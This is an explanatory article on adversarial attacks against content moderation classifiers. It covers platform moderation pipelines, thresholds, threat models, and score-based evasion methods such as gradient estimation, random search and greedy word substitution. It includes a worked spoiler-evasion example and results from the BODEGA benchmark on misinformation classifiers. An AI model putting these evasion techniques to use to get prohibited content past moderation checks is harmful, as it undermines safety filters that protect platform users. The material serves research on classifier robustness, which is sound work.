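# Attacking content moderation classifiers: queries, confidence scores and what platforms disclose

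## How automatic moderation turns a post into a decision

Content moderation is how an online platform decides which posts to leave up, restrict or remove. Large platforms receive far more posts than people could read, so they leave most of the sorting to classifiers, machine-learning models that estimate whether a post belongs to a prohibited category such as hate speech or nudity. Some users try to get prohibited posts past these models by rewording a sentence or altering an image. Computer scientists study such evasion as a kind of adversarial attack, and their experiments usually let the attacker submit many variants of a post and read the number the classifier assigns to each. Users of a real platform have much less access, and how much they have depends on how the platform processes a post and which parts of that process it shows the author.

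### From upload to appeal

TikTok's *California AB 587 Social Media Companies Terms of Service Report* (2026), which the company filed with the state's attorney general, describes most of the steps in automatic moderation. Processing begins before anyone else can view the post.

Platforms compare uploads with material they already know is prohibited. To find images of child sexual abuse, TikTok uses lists of hashes (digital fingerprints computed from files) compiled by the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in the United States and the Internet Watch Foundation in Britain. An exact fingerprint no longer matches once someone crops or re-encodes the image, so TikTok also runs similarity detection, which catches near-copies. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, also acts on new posts that match or come very close to one already found in violation, according to its *How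 enforcement technology works* (2022). The platform knows which stored item the upload resembled, but the user learns at most that the post was removed and which rule the platform applied.

Matching only detects content that someone has already identified, so the platform relies on classifiers for everything else. For a given category, the classifier assigns a post *x* a confidence score *s(x)*, usually between 0 and 1. A higher score means the post more closely resembles posts in the classifier's training data that broke the rule. The platform keeps this score inside its own systems. TikTok's models use keywords, images, titles, descriptions and audio, and the company has begun to add large language models.

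A score has no effect on the post until the platform attaches a consequence to it. Meta keeps the two jobs apart: one model predicts whether a post is, say, hate speech, and a separate enforcement system determines whether to delete it, demote it or send it to a human reviewer. The simplest link between prediction and consequence is a threshold *t*, with the rule

act if *s(x)* > *t*.

The platform can change *t* at any time without retraining the classifier. TikTok describes its threshold for automatic removal as "a high degree of confidence" and gives no number. It reserves automatic removal for the most clear-cut violations, and gives nudity and youth safety as examples. Suspicious posts that fall short of that standard go to moderators, who remove them or let them go up. TikTok can also demote a video by making it ineligible for the main recommendation feed, so that it stays on the platform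 but fewer people see it. Even if a video passes every check, TikTok's systems can send it to moderators later if it gets many views.

What the user sees depends on the action. After a removal, TikTok sends a notice in the app with the reason for the violation. After a demotion, the user can find the reason in the app's analytics menu, but only if analytics is switched on. A user who has never opened that menu may notice only a smaller audience. In the European Union, the notice must also state whether the platform used automated means to detect the post or to decide on it, according to *Automated Transparency* (Kaushal, van de Kerkhof and colleagues, 2024), a study of the Digital Services Act. TikTok does not list the score, the threshold or the distance between them among the contents of its notices.

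The last step is the appeal, which TikTok sends to human moderators. From April to June 2026 the company removed about 188.3 million videos worldwide and reinstated around 6.3 million after successful appeals, according to a press summary of its enforcement report, allAfrica's *Kenya*. That is roughly one reinstatement for every thirty removals, which probably understates the mistakes because many users never appeal. The Appeals Centre Europe, a dispute body in Dublin, judged 52% of the removals it could examine to be unjustified, as the German outlet netzpolitik.org reported in *Plattformen schludern bei Hassrede und Accountsperren*. Those were contested cases, so the figure is a poor guide to removals in general.

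### What counts as an adversarial example

Suppose a film discussion site prohibits spoilers and removes every post with a spoiler score above 0.9. A user writes "The gardener stole the necklace." The classifier returns 0.94 and the site removes the post. The user rewrites it as "It was the gardener who walked off with the necklace." The classifier returns 0.62 and the post stays up, although it gives away the same ending. The reworded sentence is an adversarial example, a post changed so that it keeps its meaning for people but receives a different decision from the classifier. If *s* is the score and *t* is the threshold, the attacker starts from a post *x* with *s(x)* > *t* and looks for an *x′* that means the same and has *s(x′)* ≤ *t*.

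Because the definition depends on the decision, a rewording can lower the score substantially and still not meet it. Suppose the first sentence had scored 0.99 and the rewording 0.91. The site would remove both. The platform could see from its logs that the rewording had covered most of the distance to the threshold, but the user would see only two removals and have no reason to prefer either wording. Much of the research on these attacks concerns what an attacker can do with or without access to the scores.

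The condition about meaning matters just as much, because a small edit can also turn a prohibited post into a permitted one. Meta illustrates this with three nearly identical pictures. The first contains a false headline about public health. The second is a screenshot of the first with a computer's menu bar along the top, and the headline is still false. In the third, someone has changed two small words to make the headline true, so it deserves a different decision. A person can easily tell these apart, but an automatic system has to detect the two changed words, which alter very few pixels, while ignoring the menu bar, which alters many. A system that treats every close resemblance as a match removes millions of accurate posts, while one that requires a closer match lets the screenshot through, which is the kind of error an attacker wants.

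### Choosing the threshold

Every threshold trades missed violations against wrongful removals, and the trade is worse than it first appears because violations are rare. Suppose a platform receives 1,000,000 posts, of which 10,000 break the rules. With a threshold of 0.9, its classifier catches 60% of the violations (6,000 posts) and wrongly flags 0.1% of the other 990,000 posts (990). With a threshold of 0.5, it catches 90% (9,000) and wrongly flags 2% (19,800).

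| Policy | Violations removed | Violations missed | Harmless posts removed | Posts people must read |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Remove above 0.9 | 6,000 | 4,000 | 990 | 0 |
| Remove above 0.5 | 9,000 | 1,000 | 19,800 | 0 |
| Remove above 0.9, review from 0.5 to 0.9 | 9,000 | 1,000 | 990 | 21,810 |

Because harmless posts outnumber violations by 99 to 1, a 2% error rate means that more than two thirds of the posts removed at the lower threshold are harmless. Lowering *t* from 0.9 to 0.5 adds 3,000 correct removals and 18,810 wrong ones, which few platforms could defend to their users. Keeping *t* at 0.9 leaves 4,000 violations online.

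In the table's last row, the platform automatically removes posts scoring above 0.9 and sends those between 0.5 and 0.9 to human reviewers. If the reviewers make no mistakes, the platform catches as many violations as it would with the low threshold and makes no more wrongful removals than with the high one. The reviewers have to read 21,810 posts, about six harmless ones for every violation, but that is still only about 2% of what they would have to read without the classifier. Real reviewers do make mistakes. If they misjudged one post in twenty, they would wrongly remove about 940 more posts, nearly doubling the number of wrongful removals, and would let 150 violations through.

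The example also shows the risk of reading a score as a probability. Only 14% of the posts that score between 0.5 and 0.9 break the rules. Scores run too high when, for instance, developers train a classifier on data where violations are much more common than on the live platform. Such scores still rank posts usefully, but a score of 0.7 does not mean a 70% chance of a violation.

If an attacker rewords a post and its score drops from 0.95 to 0.7, the post escapes automatic removal but falls in the review band, where a person reads it and can still understand the meaning the attacker preserved. To avoid both removal and review, the attacker has to get the score below 0.5. Even then, a user report or a sudden rise in views may trigger a review. A person won't necessarily read a reported post, however, because Meta uses its technology to handle user reports when that technology can analyse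 the post.

Real platforms publish some of the quantities in this example, but the figures need careful interpretation. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, collected the figures that eight large platforms reported to the European Commission for the second half of 2025. These include precision, the share of flagged posts that break the rules, and recall, the share of rule-breaking posts that the system flags. Facebook reported a precision of 96% and a recall of 52%, roughly what one would expect from a cautious threshold. TikTok reported about 98% and 94%. YouTube's recall for user content was 0.15%, which is hard to believe, and the researchers advise caution with all the data because the platforms interpret the same reporting duties differently. Facebook and Instagram also reported an accuracy of 100% after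 rounding. Accuracy, the share of all posts classified correctly, is uninformative when violations are rare, because a classifier that flagged nothing on the invented platform would still be 99% accurate.

Meta makes a claim with a similar problem in its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). The company states that it mistakenly removed less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of pieces of content that people produced on Facebook and Instagram in a quarter. That figure is a share of all content, but a user whose post has disappeared would want to know the share of removals that are mistaken. The invented platform with its threshold at 0.9 mistakenly removes 990 posts in a million, which is also just under 0.1%, yet one in seven of its removals is wrong.

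### How much of the work is automatic

TikTok publishes the clearest figures on automated removals. From April to June 2026, automated systems made 97.4% of its video removals worldwide, the highest share the company has reported, according to allAfrica. A year earlier, they had removed 163.9 million of about 189 million videos, or 87%, according to HapaKenya's *TikTok Q2 2025 report details massive Global content enforcement* (2025). In the European Union, TikTok reported that automated systems acted on 93.8% of violating content without human review in the second half of 2025, and that 97.6% of those automated decisions were correct, according to Social Media Today's *TikTok publishes latest EU usage, enforcement data*. The accuracy figure comes from TikTok's assessment of its own decisions.

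These percentages cover only removals, which are a very small part of what the systems decide. TikTok's 188.3 million removals were about 0.4% of the 42.2 billion videos published in the quarter. Automated checks also examine the other videos before they appear, and if the checks find nothing, the video goes up without a moderator having looked at it. Attackers want this outcome, and the published percentages don't include it.

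No comparable number exists for the whole industry. In the EU's public database of moderation decisions, Trujillo and colleagues found that TikTok marked 91% of its entries for the second half of 2025 as fully automated, while Pinterest marked 99% as partly automated. X marked almost none as automated, although it acted on most of the posts within a day of their creation, which the researchers consider implausible for human work. Facebook and Instagram marked no entries as fully automated, even though Meta described extensive automation in its separate reports to the European Commission. Differences this large reflect companies' reporting practices at least as much as their moderation.

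At Meta, the more consequential change is in the review band itself. By June 2026, AI systems were doing about half of the company's content review, according to *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026). The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, which draws on Financial Times reporting, adds that large language models had taken over roughly half of the requests that used to go to human moderators, and that Meta planned to exceed 90% for some types of content by the end of the year. Meta says the new systems make 13% fewer mistakes than people and find 10% more violations. Some employees disagree, and told the Guardian that the systems miss nuance, particularly outside English, and take down posts that should have stayed (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*). People still make some decisions,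 including the final ones on appeals against disabled accounts, according to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026).

This weakens the worked example's assumption that a post in the uncertain band goes to a human reader, who would not be fooled by a rewording that kept the meaning. When a language model does the second reading, the attacker faces another classifier. It may well be a better one, since Meta says its new systems recognize slang and code words that older models missed, but it can still classify two sentences with the same meaning differently.

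## What the attacker is assumed to know and to see

A classifier may block one sentence and pass another with the same meaning, but an attacker still has to find the one that passes. How hard that is depends on what the attacker knows about the classifier and sees after each attempt. Security researchers state their assumptions about both in a threat model, a description of the attacker that others can compare with real conditions. A published success rate holds only for the attacker in its threat model, so an attack that nearly always works in a laboratory may be of little use to someone with an ordinary account.

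### The elements of a threat model

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) describes an attacker by goal, knowledge, capabilities and strategy. On the invented film site, the goal is to publish a spoiler that readers will understand. Knowledge covers the learning algorithm, the features of a post that the classifier uses, and its training data. For instance, a user who knows that the site trained its classifier on posts from a single fan forum can guess that the training data included little slang from anywhere else.

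In content moderation, the attacker capabilities that matter most are how many queries the attacker can make, what output the attacker sees and what changes the attacker may make to a post. In a query, the attacker submits a post or a variant of it and receives the classifier's response. The query budget is the number of queries an attacker can make before the platform blocks the account or the attacker gives up. The output may be a confidence score or only a decision. On the film site, the decision alone did not show the drop from 0.99 to 0.91.

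The limits on what an attacker may change determine what still counts as the same post. Researchers who attack image classifiers usually limit how much the pixels may change, so that people notice no difference. Text has no equivalent of this invisible noise, so an attacker has to replace characters, words or whole sentences, and any replacement can alter the meaning.

The threat model should also include what an attacker loses when an attempt fails, because a defence can work by increasing that loss as well as by making success harder. In most experiments, a rejected variant wastes a little computing time. On a platform, the attacker can lose the account, which matters a great deal to someone with years of followers and very little to a spammer with a thousand disposable profiles. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on attacks against machine learning and defences against them, and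 found that 27% did not mention economics. Many of the others measured some kind of cost but left out the attacker's time and expertise.

### White-box, black-box and grey-box access

With white-box access, the attacker has the model, including its weights, the numbers it learned in training. The attacker can then calculate the gradient of the score, which shows how a small change to each part of the input would raise or lower *s(x)*. This lets the attacker change the parts with the most influence. With black-box access, the attacker knows nothing about the inside of the model and can only submit inputs and observe outputs. With grey-box access, the attacker sees outputs and knows some facts about the model, but not its weights.

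Researchers use these labels loosely. Apruzzese and colleagues found one paper that called an attacker "gray-box" for knowing almost everything except the training data, and another that called an attacker with the same knowledge "white-box". A third described its black-box attacker, in a single sentence, as having no access to the target model and as having access through an API, an interface that lets software send requests. Apruzzese and colleagues want researchers to drop the box terms and state what the attacker knows about each component of the system. An attacker who has a perfect copy of a classifier but doesn't know how the platform prepares posts before classifying them still has only limited knowledge of the system.

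### The access that BODEGA grants

*Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment* (Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion, 2023) introduced BODEGA, a benchmark for attacks on misinformation classifiers. Its four tasks are recognizing hyperpartisan news, propaganda, false claims and rumours. The researchers wanted conditions that resembled a content filter on a social network, and argued that neither pure white-box nor pure black-box access matched those conditions.

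They reject the white-box assumption because platforms rarely publish their models and probably update them often to keep up with current topics. They consider the black-box assumption, that no information about a model ever gets out, too strict. Developers of text classifiers tend to copy whichever design performs best, so an attacker can reasonably guess that a platform has built on a popular language model such as BERT.

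BODEGA gives the attacker grey-box access. For any text, the attacker receives both the decision and the score behind it. The attacker also gets the training data and a general description of the architecture, and can make unlimited queries, although the benchmark counts them.

| Element | Attacker in BODEGA | Ordinary user of a large platform |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the model | General description of the architecture | Guesses from research and company statements |
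| Training data | All of it | At most, public posts that resemble it |
| Queries | Unlimited, but counted | Limited by the platform |
| Output | Decision and score for any text | A notice after removal, or just a smaller audience |
| Permitted changes | Any part of the text, including other people's replies | The user's own posts and replies |
| Cost of failure | None | Possible loss of the account |

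The argument about popular designs supports only the first row. BERT's wide use does not make companies more likely to reveal a score or hand over training data. Assuming the attacker has the training data is a particularly large concession, because they can then train a surrogate model, a private stand-in for the platform's classifier, and query it without limit.

Przybyła and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers can't send unlimited queries and receive numerical scores, "with platforms revealing almost nothing regarding their automatic content moderation processes". They add that regulation might change this, and give the EU's Digital Services Act, which had recently been agreed, as an example. The relevance of such experiments to real platforms therefore depends on how much of an attack's success remains when the attacker has few queries and no score, and on whether EU law makes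 any of the missing information available.

### Which mistakes count as success

In an untargeted attack, any change in the classifier's decision counts as a success. Let *y* = 1 if a post *x* is prohibited, and *f(x)* = 1 if the classifier flags it. The attacker needs only an altered post *x′* with *f(x′)* ≠ *f(x)*. On the film site, the attacker could succeed by rewording a harmless remark about the costumes (*y* = 0) until the classifier mistook it for a spoiler, or by rewording a missed spoiler (*y* = 1) until the classifier caught it. Both show that the classifier is brittle, but neither helps anyone who wants to publish spoilers.

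The case that matters for moderation is prohibited content wrongly accepted. BODEGA treats it as a targeted attack, with three conditions:

*y* = 1, *f(x)* = 1 and *f(x′)* = 0.

The text must belong to the prohibited category, the classifier must have caught the original, and the reworded version must get through.

A benchmark's untargeted results are a poor substitute for its targeted ones. Only about 29% of the sentences in BODEGA's propaganda data contain propaganda, so most attacks in an untargeted test are on text that nobody would need to disguise. Untargeted results can also make targeted attacks look either easier or harder than they are. Przybyła and colleagues found targeted attacks harder than untargeted ones for fact checking, but much easier for propaganda and rumours.

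### Other assumptions about access

*SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), by Suya, Suri and colleagues, makes finer distinctions than the three boxes. It classifies 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers by four features of the threat model. The first is whether the attacker can query the target and adjust to its responses. The second is how much each response contains, which ranges from only a label, to scores for the few most likely labels, to scores for all of them. The third and fourth are how closely the attacker's own data resembles the target's training data and whether there is enough of it to train a useful model.

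BODEGA's attacker is at the generous end of all four. Its classifiers choose between only two labels, so the score for one determines the score for the other. A platform's user gets at best a label without a score, and may be able to collect many public posts that only partly resemble the training data. Suya and colleagues consider an attacker with ample but imperfect data perhaps the most relevant case in practice, yet they found no attack designed for one. Their survey covers images and ends in 2023, so such attacks may exist in later work on text. Their scale also treats an immediate refusal and a removal two days later as the same label, although the delay alone could make a search that needs hundreds of responses impractical.

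Some recent work on text assumes a weaker attacker. In *What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss*, Yang, Malloy and colleagues (2026) assume someone with an ordinary account who can change only the content of a post and has no access to the moderation system's design, training data or internal rules. This attacker sees whether the system judged the post safe and, "when available", a confidence score. The attack could therefore be score-based, using the score to guide the search, or decision-based, using only the decision. The thirteen moderation systems in their tests include commercial APIs and open-source models, which respond directly to whoever queries them, unlike the moderation system of a social network.

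Yang and colleagues also assume the attacker can survey a few people to check that the harmful message is still readable. A message that passes this check should be readable to a human moderator too.

*RedHerring Attack* (Rusert, 2025) includes a human moderator in its threat model. Its hypothetical website has a classifier that can reject posts outright and a detector that checks the remaining posts for signs of tampering. If the detector raises an alarm, a moderator reviews the post along with both models' labels. The attacker wants the detector to raise false alarms while the classifier keeps giving correct answers, until the moderators stop trusting the detector. This moderation setup is closer to how platforms arrange their checks than a lone classifier is. But adding a moderator does not reduce the attacker's access, which is less realistic because it includes labels and confidence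 scores from both models, even though the detector's output is meant for the moderators.

### Whether real attackers search like this

Besides objecting to the missing score, Apruzzese and colleagues argue that most researchers attack a single model, while real attackers face a system of many parts and usually get past it by low-effort guesswork. One author worked at Meta, and the paper describes how Facebook defends itself against spam.

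Facebook first checks whether a script or bot is behind an action, then whether the account obtained its access legitimately, and then whether it behaves like a normal user. The classifiers that researchers usually attack, such as those for nudity and hate speech, come last. Blocked attackers typically can't tell which check blocked them. Mild suspicion raised by one check can lower the posting limit that another applies to the account. Facebook may remove the post, ban the user, show a CAPTCHA (a test meant to stop bots) or wait, and it may respond differently to identical posts.

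Apruzzese and colleagues call such a system "invisible" because its users may not know whether anything happened, when, or why. This is a harder problem for the attacker than a hidden score. A decision-based attack treats the outcome as a function of the post alone, *f(x)*. On Facebook the outcome also depends on the account and its history, so a removal may have nothing to do with the wording the attacker just changed. This description of Facebook's design includes no figures for how often attackers succeed.

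Apruzzese and colleagues looked for evidence of what attackers do in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of failures that held more than 1,600 reports in August 2022. Searching for "evasion" returned two results, and searching for "adversarial machine learning" returned six. These counts are weak evidence, because people can only report the evasions they notice.

Their study of phishing pages, fake websites that imitate real ones to steal passwords, is more informative. In July 2022 a commercial detector marked 9,174 pages as uncertain and sent them to human analysts. The researchers looked through about 4,600 of these to find 100 that might be adversarial examples. Of the 100, 25 altered the style of the company's name, 23 blurred the logo and 20 used cropping. Phishers have used tricks like these for decades, and none requires any calculation. But the sample includes only pages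 marked as uncertain, so it would miss any page from a more sophisticated attacker that the detector accepted with high confidence.

The third piece of evidence is a 2021 contest in which participants altered ten phishing pages to get them past seven detectors without changing how the pages looked. They received a score for every query and could submit as often as they liked, much as in BODEGA. Four teams evaded every detector on every page. The winners relied on their knowledge of HTML, the language of web pages, and needed 320 queries, while the fourth-placed team, which had apparently automated its search, used 9,982. The contest favoured expertise because its rules rewarded using fewer queries. An attacker who could query freely might well prefer the automated search, which probably took less human effort.

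None of this proves the claim in the title of *Real Attackers Don’t Compute Gradients*, because an altered page doesn't show whether its maker used an algorithm or a hunch. When Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) presented the paper at a conference, they wrote on a slide, "We cannot prove it (yet)." *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), which concerns systems that detect network intrusions, repeats the claim but credits it to Apruzzese and colleagues, so it is not independent confirmation.

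The claim is also narrower than it sounds, because an attacker can search without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) argues that an attacker could try random changes, keep whichever works best and repeat. BODEGA's attackers never see the weights, so they also have to search by trial and error. Their attacks may still be unrealistic, because attackers lack scores and queries on real platforms and because an easier trick might be enough.

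Apruzzese and colleagues reproduce a 2022 Twitter exchange in which practitioners and a researcher argued over priorities. Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, asked why his team should prioritize adversarial examples when so many other, more common attacks already got through. He also predicted that Sophos would block most published attacks within hours if anyone used them at scale. Battista Biggio, a researcher in the field, replied that automated search can expose blind spots even in complex systems, and that people should know when a model has failed to learn what they expect. Apruzzese and colleagues think both have a point, since Berlin was concerned with mass attacks and Biggio with subtle ones. They add that it is reasonable for research to assume an attacker with perfect knowledge, and for companies with limited budgets to deal with common threats first.

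Some real attackers have considerable resources. *Facebook Immune System*, a 2011 paper by the Facebook engineers Stein, Chen and Mangla, described phishers, fraudsters and spammers with ample funding, full-time skilled staff, hijacked accounts and global networks of infected computers. Such a group could spread its queries over many accounts and accept losing some of them. Apruzzese and colleagues expect most of the hate speech and nudity that reaches Facebook's final layer to come from real users acting on a small scale, who have neither the accounts nor the staff. A query budget that is realistic for a spammer would be far too large for these users.

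Testing against a strong attacker is still useful because an attacker who receives a score can ignore it, and so can do anything that an attacker who sees only the decision can do. If a classifier withstands every rewording that an attacker with the score could find, it also withstands any that an attacker without the score could find. However, a high success rate with scores and unlimited queries may shrink to almost nothing without them. The test also covers only the changes it permits, so a phishing detector that withstands every small adjustment of pixels may still miss a page with a cropped logo.

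## Searching with the confidence score

With the confidence score, an attacker can see whether a change moved a post towards acceptance, even when the platform still removes the post. On the film site, the spoiler whose score fell from 0.99 to 0.91 stayed blocked, but an attacker who saw both scores would keep the new wording and make further changes to it. Suppose a post gets through only after the attacker replaces three particular words, and each word has ten possible substitutes, of which one works. If each working substitute lowers the score on its own, the attacker can find them one word at a time, in at most 30 queries. An attacker who sees only decisions may have to try all 1,000 combinations, because the platform removes the post for every combination except the right one.

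Words in real sentences affect one another, so the saving is rarely this simple. Score-based attacks differ mainly in how they choose the next change to try, and researchers developed many of these methods on images before adapting them to text.

### Estimating the gradient of an image

An image classifier receives a list of numbers, three for each pixel (the amounts of red, green and blue). An attacker without the model's weights can't calculate the gradient, but can estimate it. The attacker raises one of the numbers slightly, then lowers it by the same amount, and compares the two scores:

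*gᵢ* ≈ (*s(x + heᵢ)* − *s(x − heᵢ)*) / 2*h*

Here *x* is the image, *h* is a small step and *eᵢ* is a change in the *i*-th number alone. If *h* is 0.01 and the score is 0.9402 after the increase and 0.9398 after the decrease, then *gᵢ* is 0.0004 / 0.02 = 0.02. Because *gᵢ* is positive, lowering the *i*-th number should lower the score. Once the attacker has an estimate for every number, they change the whole image slightly in the direction that lowers the score, then repeat the process.

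Each estimate takes two queries. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, so a single step takes 301,056 queries. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, calculated that a step needs 536,406 queries for the larger images used by Inception-v3, an image classifier. They added that an attack may need hundreds of steps, and even one hundred would take more than 53 million queries.

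Chen and colleagues therefore estimated the gradient for only a few randomly chosen numbers at a time and changed those immediately. They also searched for a small pattern of noise, 32 by 32 pixels, and enlarged it to cover the image, which cut the numbers to adjust from 268,203 to 3,072. If the small pattern couldn't fool the classifier, they moved to a finer one and concentrated on the areas where the earlier search had made the largest changes. Rough estimates were good enough, because an attacker mostly needs to know whether to raise or lower a number.

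Such attacks still needed many queries. In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) estimated that earlier methods needed millions of queries to get a particular wrong label from a classifier trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs.

### Random directions and random search

To reduce the cost, Ilyas and colleagues changed all the numbers at once. Their attack adds a faint pattern of random noise to the image and queries the classifier, then subtracts the same pattern and queries again. If the score is lower after the addition, the pattern points at least partly in a useful direction. The attack repeats this with *n* different patterns, weights each one by the difference it made, and averages them:

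*g* ≈ (1 / 2*nσ*) Σ (*s(x + σuᵢ)* − *s(x − σuᵢ)*) *uᵢ*

Here *uᵢ* is the *i*-th pattern and *σ* sets its strength. This is a version of natural evolution strategies, a family of methods that improve a solution by testing random variations of it. With 50 patterns, each step takes 100 queries regardless of image size. The estimate is much noisier than a full gradient, but the attacker can take far more steps with the same number of queries.

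Ilyas and colleagues tested the attack on Inception-v3 with 1,000 photographs. For each one, they randomly chose a wrong label that the attack had to make the classifier give. The attack succeeded on 99.2% of the photographs, with a median of 11,550 queries, about 2% of the number that Chen and colleagues had calculated for one full gradient.

Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019) used no gradient in *Square Attack*. Their method, random search, makes a random change, queries the classifier once, and keeps the change only if the score improves. Each change alters the colour of a square at a random position, and the squares shrink as the search goes on. Squares work well against the classifiers they attacked because those classifiers process an image in small local patches. The method limits how far any pixel value may move, which keeps the noise faint.

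On ImageNet, the Square Attack needed 1.8 to 3 times fewer queries on average than the best earlier attack of the same kind. The search could use up to 10,000 queries per image. Any wrong label counted as a success, an easier goal than the one Ilyas and colleagues set, so the two sets of figures are not directly comparable.

More surprisingly, the Square Attack sometimes outperformed white-box attacks, which can calculate the exact gradient. Some defences make a classifier's gradient useless to an attacker without making the classifier harder to fool. Attacks that follow the gradient then fail, but random search still finds inputs that fool the classifier. A defender who tests only with gradient-based attacks may therefore overestimate how safe the classifier is.

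In the survey by Suya and colleagues, which covers work up to 2023, efficient random search was the state of the art for attackers who could see the full scores and had a fixed limit on the noise they could add. Estimating the gradient still worked better for attackers who wanted the smallest possible change. All these query counts come from classifiers of ordinary photographs that returned a score for every query, so they are a poor guide to how many queries an attack on a moderation system would need.

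### Replacing words one at a time

An attacker can't change a word by a small numerical amount, so a search on text has to try whole replacements. *Don't Search for a Search Method* (2021) adapted the ZOO attack to text under the name DiscreteZOO, but according to its subtitle, "Simple Heuristics Suffice for Adversarial Text Attacks". One widely used heuristic is greedy word replacement, which changes one word at a time, always choosing the replacement that lowers the score most.

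The attacker first finds out which words matter. For each word *i*, they query the text without it and calculate the fall in the score:

importance of word *i* = *s(x)* − *s(x without word i)*

The attacker then starts with the most important word, tries substitutes with a similar meaning and keeps the one that gives the lowest score. If the classifier still flags the text, the attacker goes on to the next word. The search stops when the decision changes or no words are left.

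Suppose a user of the film site wants to post "The butler finally confesses to the theft." The threshold is 0.9, and the attacker doesn't test small words such as "the". The scores are invented for this example.

| Query | Text | Score | Result |
|---:|---|---:|---|
| 1 | The butler finally confesses to the theft. | 0.97 | Removed |
| 2 | The finally confesses to the theft. | 0.94 | Removed |
| 3 | The butler confesses to the theft. | 0.96 | Removed |
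| 4 | The butler finally to the theft. | 0.89 | Accepted |
| 5 | The butler finally confesses to the. | 0.92 | Removed |
| 6 | The butler finally admits to the theft. | 0.95 | Removed |
| 7 | The butler finally owns up to the theft. | 0.93 | Removed |
| 8 | The butler finally owns up to the robbery. | 0.94 | Removed |
| 9 | The butler finally owns up to the pilfering. | 0.88 | Accepted |

In queries 2 to 5, the attacker ranks the words by removing them one at a time. Removing "confesses" lowers the score by 0.08, "theft" by 0.05, "butler" by 0.03 and "finally" by 0.01. Query 4 gets past the classifier, but the sentence no longer gives away the ending, so it is not an adversarial example. The attacker then tries two substitutes for "confesses" and keeps "owns up", which has the lower score. "Robbery" raises the score, and "pilfering" brings it below the threshold. Without the scores, the attacker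 could not have told queries 6 and 7 apart and would have had no reason to build on "owns up".

The search takes roughly one query for the original, one for each word in the ranking and one for each substitute. In the example, that is 1 + 4 + 4 = 9 queries. A longer text takes more queries before the attacker has replaced anything.

The greedy method can also get stuck because it discards every change that doesn't immediately lower the score. If two substitutes lower the score only when used together, it will never find them. Genetic algorithms reduce this risk by keeping many variants at once and combining the most promising, but they use many more queries.

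Przybyła and colleagues describe a real case from BODEGA. A sentence in the propaganda data began "Despite the hysteria of the left" and called the Trump administration firm in its dealings with Russia. The classifier labelled it propaganda with 94.76% certainty. The attack tested 26 reformulations before it replaced "Despite" with "Given", and the classifier then labelled the sentence not propaganda with 54.65% certainty. The propaganda score fell from about 0.95 to 0.45, just below the benchmark's usual threshold of 0.5.

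The researchers count this as a good adversarial example because the meaning changed little. Replacing "Despite" with "Given" turns a contrast into a reason, which makes the sentence slightly odd. But the loaded word "hysteria" is still there, and a person looking for propaganda would probably have flagged the sentence for that word rather than for "Despite".

### How BODEGA measures an attack

BODEGA combines its four misinformation tasks with eight attack methods and four classifiers, which the researchers call victims. Each task has about 400 texts to attack. The texts are whole news articles, single sentences for propaganda, claims paired with evidence from Wikipedia, and Twitter threads for rumours. Each attack has a targeted and an untargeted version, which makes 256 experiments in total.

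Six of the eight methods replace words. One of them, BERT-ATTACK, hides each word in turn to find the important ones and then uses the language model BERT to suggest replacements that fit the context. DeepWordBug alters characters inside important words, so that a person still recognizes the word but the classifier may not. SCPN rephrases the whole text and is the only method that does not use the score.

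Counting changed decisions would be a poor measure of these methods, because an attacker can change almost any decision by replacing the whole text. Other researchers often set a limit on how much the text may change, but it is hard to tell how many words someone can swap in a news article before its label no longer applies. Przybyła and colleagues instead give every altered text a quality score:

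BODEGA score = confusion × semantic similarity × character similarity

The BODEGA score is the product of confusion, semantic similarity and character similarity. Confusion is 1 if the classifier changed its decision and 0 otherwise. Semantic similarity is BLEURT's score, between 0 and 1. BLEURT is a model that estimates how close two sentences are in meaning. Character similarity is 1 minus the number of single-character edits divided by the length of the longer text. If an attack changes the decision with two edits in a text of 100 characters, and BLEURT returns 0.7, the BODEGA score is 1 × 0.7 × 0.98, or about 0.69. A failed attack scores 0, and a method's result is its average score over all the texts.

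The table shows untargeted results for five of the methods, averaged over the four victims. Query counts are per text attempted, including the failures.

| Method | News: decisions changed | News: queries | News: BODEGA score | Sentences: decisions changed | Sentences: queries | Sentences: BODEGA score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| BERT-ATTACK | 90% | 910 | 0.56 | 72% | 76 | 0.46 |
| Genetic | 81% | 1,741 | 0.38 | 84% | 887 | 0.49 |
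| TextFooler | 77% | 793 | 0.34 | 72% | 62 | 0.41 |
| DeepWordBug | 33% | 391 | 0.25 | 26% | 27 | 0.20 |
| SCPN | 82% | 12 | 0.00 | 54% | 12 | 0.11 |

SCPN's results show why the quality score matters. It changed 82% of decisions on news articles with only 12 queries per article, but its output had almost nothing in common with the originals, and its BODEGA score was 0.00.

The Genetic method changed more decisions on sentences than BERT-ATTACK and had a slightly higher BODEGA score, but it used nearly twelve times as many queries. An attacker limited to few queries would choose BERT-ATTACK or TextFooler. Some recent experiments stop the attacker at 50 queries, so even 76 would be too many.

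### Long texts and large models

BERT-ATTACK needed about twelve times as many queries for a news article as for a sentence, largely because ranking the words takes one query per word. But a long article gives the attacker more words to choose from, so the attacker can change a smaller share of the text. BERT-ATTACK altered about 3% of the characters in news articles and 9% in sentences. Articles also tend to repeat their message, so changing a few words does little damage to the message.

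A long text isn't necessarily easy to attack. The rumour threads also took many queries, 860 on average, and BERT-ATTACK changed only 62% of the decisions. Przybyła and colleagues suggest that each post in a thread carries its own clues, so the attacker has to alter many of them. But these attacks were untargeted, and most threads in the data are not rumours. BERT-ATTACK did much better when the attacker had to disguise rumours that the classifier had caught.

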